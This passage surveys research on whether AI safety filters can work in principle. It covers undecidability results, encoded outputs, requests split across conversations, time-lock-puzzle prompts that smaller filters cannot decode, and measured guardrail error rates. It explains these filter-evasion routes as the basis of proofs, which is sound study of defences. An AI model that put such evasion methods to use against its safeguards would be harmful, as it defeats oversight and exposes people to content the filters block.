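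Allowing a model to reject inputs has some value. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a robust classifier at ε/2 can be turned into a slow but robust detector at ε. Certified defences fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had 39% certified accuracy at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255. A detector might therefore cope with perturbations about twice as large as a classifier can.

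The proof requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to x′ through x̂ is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not satisfy this. The check also does not apply to the prompt classifiers, because jailbreaks have no original input to measure from.

### Judging what a text means

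The theorems about text filters concern meaning rather than distance. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with model outputs that are computer programs. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

This is because a program can run an unrelated calculation first and do something harmful only if that calculation finishes. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could be used to determine whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case.

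The theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory and to a filter that must never make a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that deployed filters do not meet those conditions, because real inputs, outputs and memory are finite. They still take the result as a warning, because malware detection is also difficult in practice. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that prompt filters have a similar limit.

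Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden texts and allows all others exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. Such a filter exists for a list of banned phrases, but any filter for "programs that do harm" must misjudge infinitely many texts.

If output length is limited, there are only finitely many possible texts, so a perfect filter exists in principle, even if only as an enormous table. Without a limit, a filter that makes infinitely many errors can still have a low error rate. For example, a filter could store a finite list of texts that covers 99.9% of what the model writes, pass the permitted ones and block everything else. It would let nothing forbidden through and wrongly block less than 0.1% of outputs. However, no general method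 can build such filters when the policy is undecidable.

Amer and colleagues also point out that an operator can sometimes avoid the problem by controlling actions. A monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can perfectly enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions without having to predict from the text what the program will do.

Theorems about undecidability do not predict a classifier's error rates in practice, so these must be measured. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of legitimate cases. On AgentDojo, it flagged only 54% of injections and wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate cases. The paper attributes the gap to the classifier's training, which covered harmful content but not violations of an agent's instructions.

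### Encoded answers and divided requests

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem, which allows for limits on length, shows that a filter must block either everything or nothing under certain assumptions. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the filter has access only to the output and no information about which encodings the user can reverse. Encoded harmful text also counts as harmful whenever the recipient can decode it.

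The proof matches each harmless text with a harmful text that some encoding turns into it. A soup recipe, for example, could be an encoded version of something dangerous, and the filter could not detect this. If it has to block every text that someone with the right key could decode into a harmful one, it has to block the recipe too.

Deployed filters rarely face conditions this severe. Models make mistakes when they apply complicated encodings, as they did in Anthropic's tests of disguised answers. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that examine prompts and outputs together, as an exchange classifier does, according to Glukhov and colleagues, so it better describes a filter that reads only the output.

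Their last argument, which needs no code, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. A filter that judges each answer separately would allow every piece, even if it made no mistakes. In the extreme case, a filter that permits only two different answers still lets the user receive one yes-or-no signal at a time, and enough of these signals can spell out any text.

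In the extreme case, at eight signals per character, a text of 6,000 characters would take 48,000 separate answers, which an operator ought to notice. The ordinary version is more realistic, but the user must know what to ask for and how the pieces fit together, and someone who knows that may gain less from the model. Many deployed filters do meet the central assumption, because they judge one exchange or conversation at a time. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend borrowing from computer security, for example by monitoring users and controlling access.

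### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to check every prompt without adding much computation, so it usually has far less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can make filtering impossible.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. The best-known kind starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

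r^(2^t) mod n.

With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, squaring r five times and keeping the remainder after division by 33 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Somebody who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut, because the remainders repeat every time the exponent grows by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. The exponent 2⁵ = 32 can therefore be reduced to 12, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4. When n and t are huge, the setter, who knows the factors of n, still finishes quickly, but cryptographers believe that anyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

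In the proof, the solution to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Writing an ordinary prompt involves many arbitrary choices of wording, and in the proof these digits determine those choices. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the resulting prompt from an innocent one, but a model with enough time can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the request.

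The theorem has four assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers accept.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. This is true of small classifiers such as Prompt Guard, but not of Anthropic's first prototype, whose classifiers were as large as the model they guarded.
- The filter's developers can query the model, but the filter cannot use the model's parameters or activations. Llama Guard fits this description, while Anthropic's linear probe does not.
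- The model recovers and obeys hidden requests. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and concede that its behaviour is contrived.

The last assumption matters most. The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast external filter, which rules out a general guarantee that a small filter will work with every model. It does not show that the models now in service defeat every such filter. A milder gap between small and large models does occur in practice. For example, Prompt Guard missed every Base64 request that the much larger Llama Guard 4 caught.

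Other theorems cover filters with more computing power than the model, but under more unusual conditions. Such a filter can still fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model publishes a key for attackers to use. The theorem on output filters also allows a more powerful filter, but it assumes a kind of harm that nobody can recognise efficiently from the text, whereas weapon instructions are easier to recognise.

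Another theorem concerns filters that rewrite prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. It builds on watermarking, which hides a statistical signature in a text's word choices. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden request can survive them too. Nobody has yet built a watermark that provably survives all rewording that preserves meaning, so the theorem does not show that paraphrasing must fail.

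Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in real models. As they gave several types of filter more queries, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. However, they measured harm mainly by keywords, which can flag a harmless answer and miss a harmful one. The remaining rate could partly be measurement error, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

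The theorem on prompt filters does not cover methods that read the model's activations, but these methods do not guarantee safety either. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers a model away from unsafe internal states, explains that developers have only finite data from which to learn what an unsafe state looks like, and that later layers can still turn an apparently safe state into unsafe text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification to classifiers built on three language models, and in every one it found regions of harmful internal representations that the classifier would accept. Some points in those regions may not correspond to any text a person could write, so there may be fewer usable attacks than the regions suggest.
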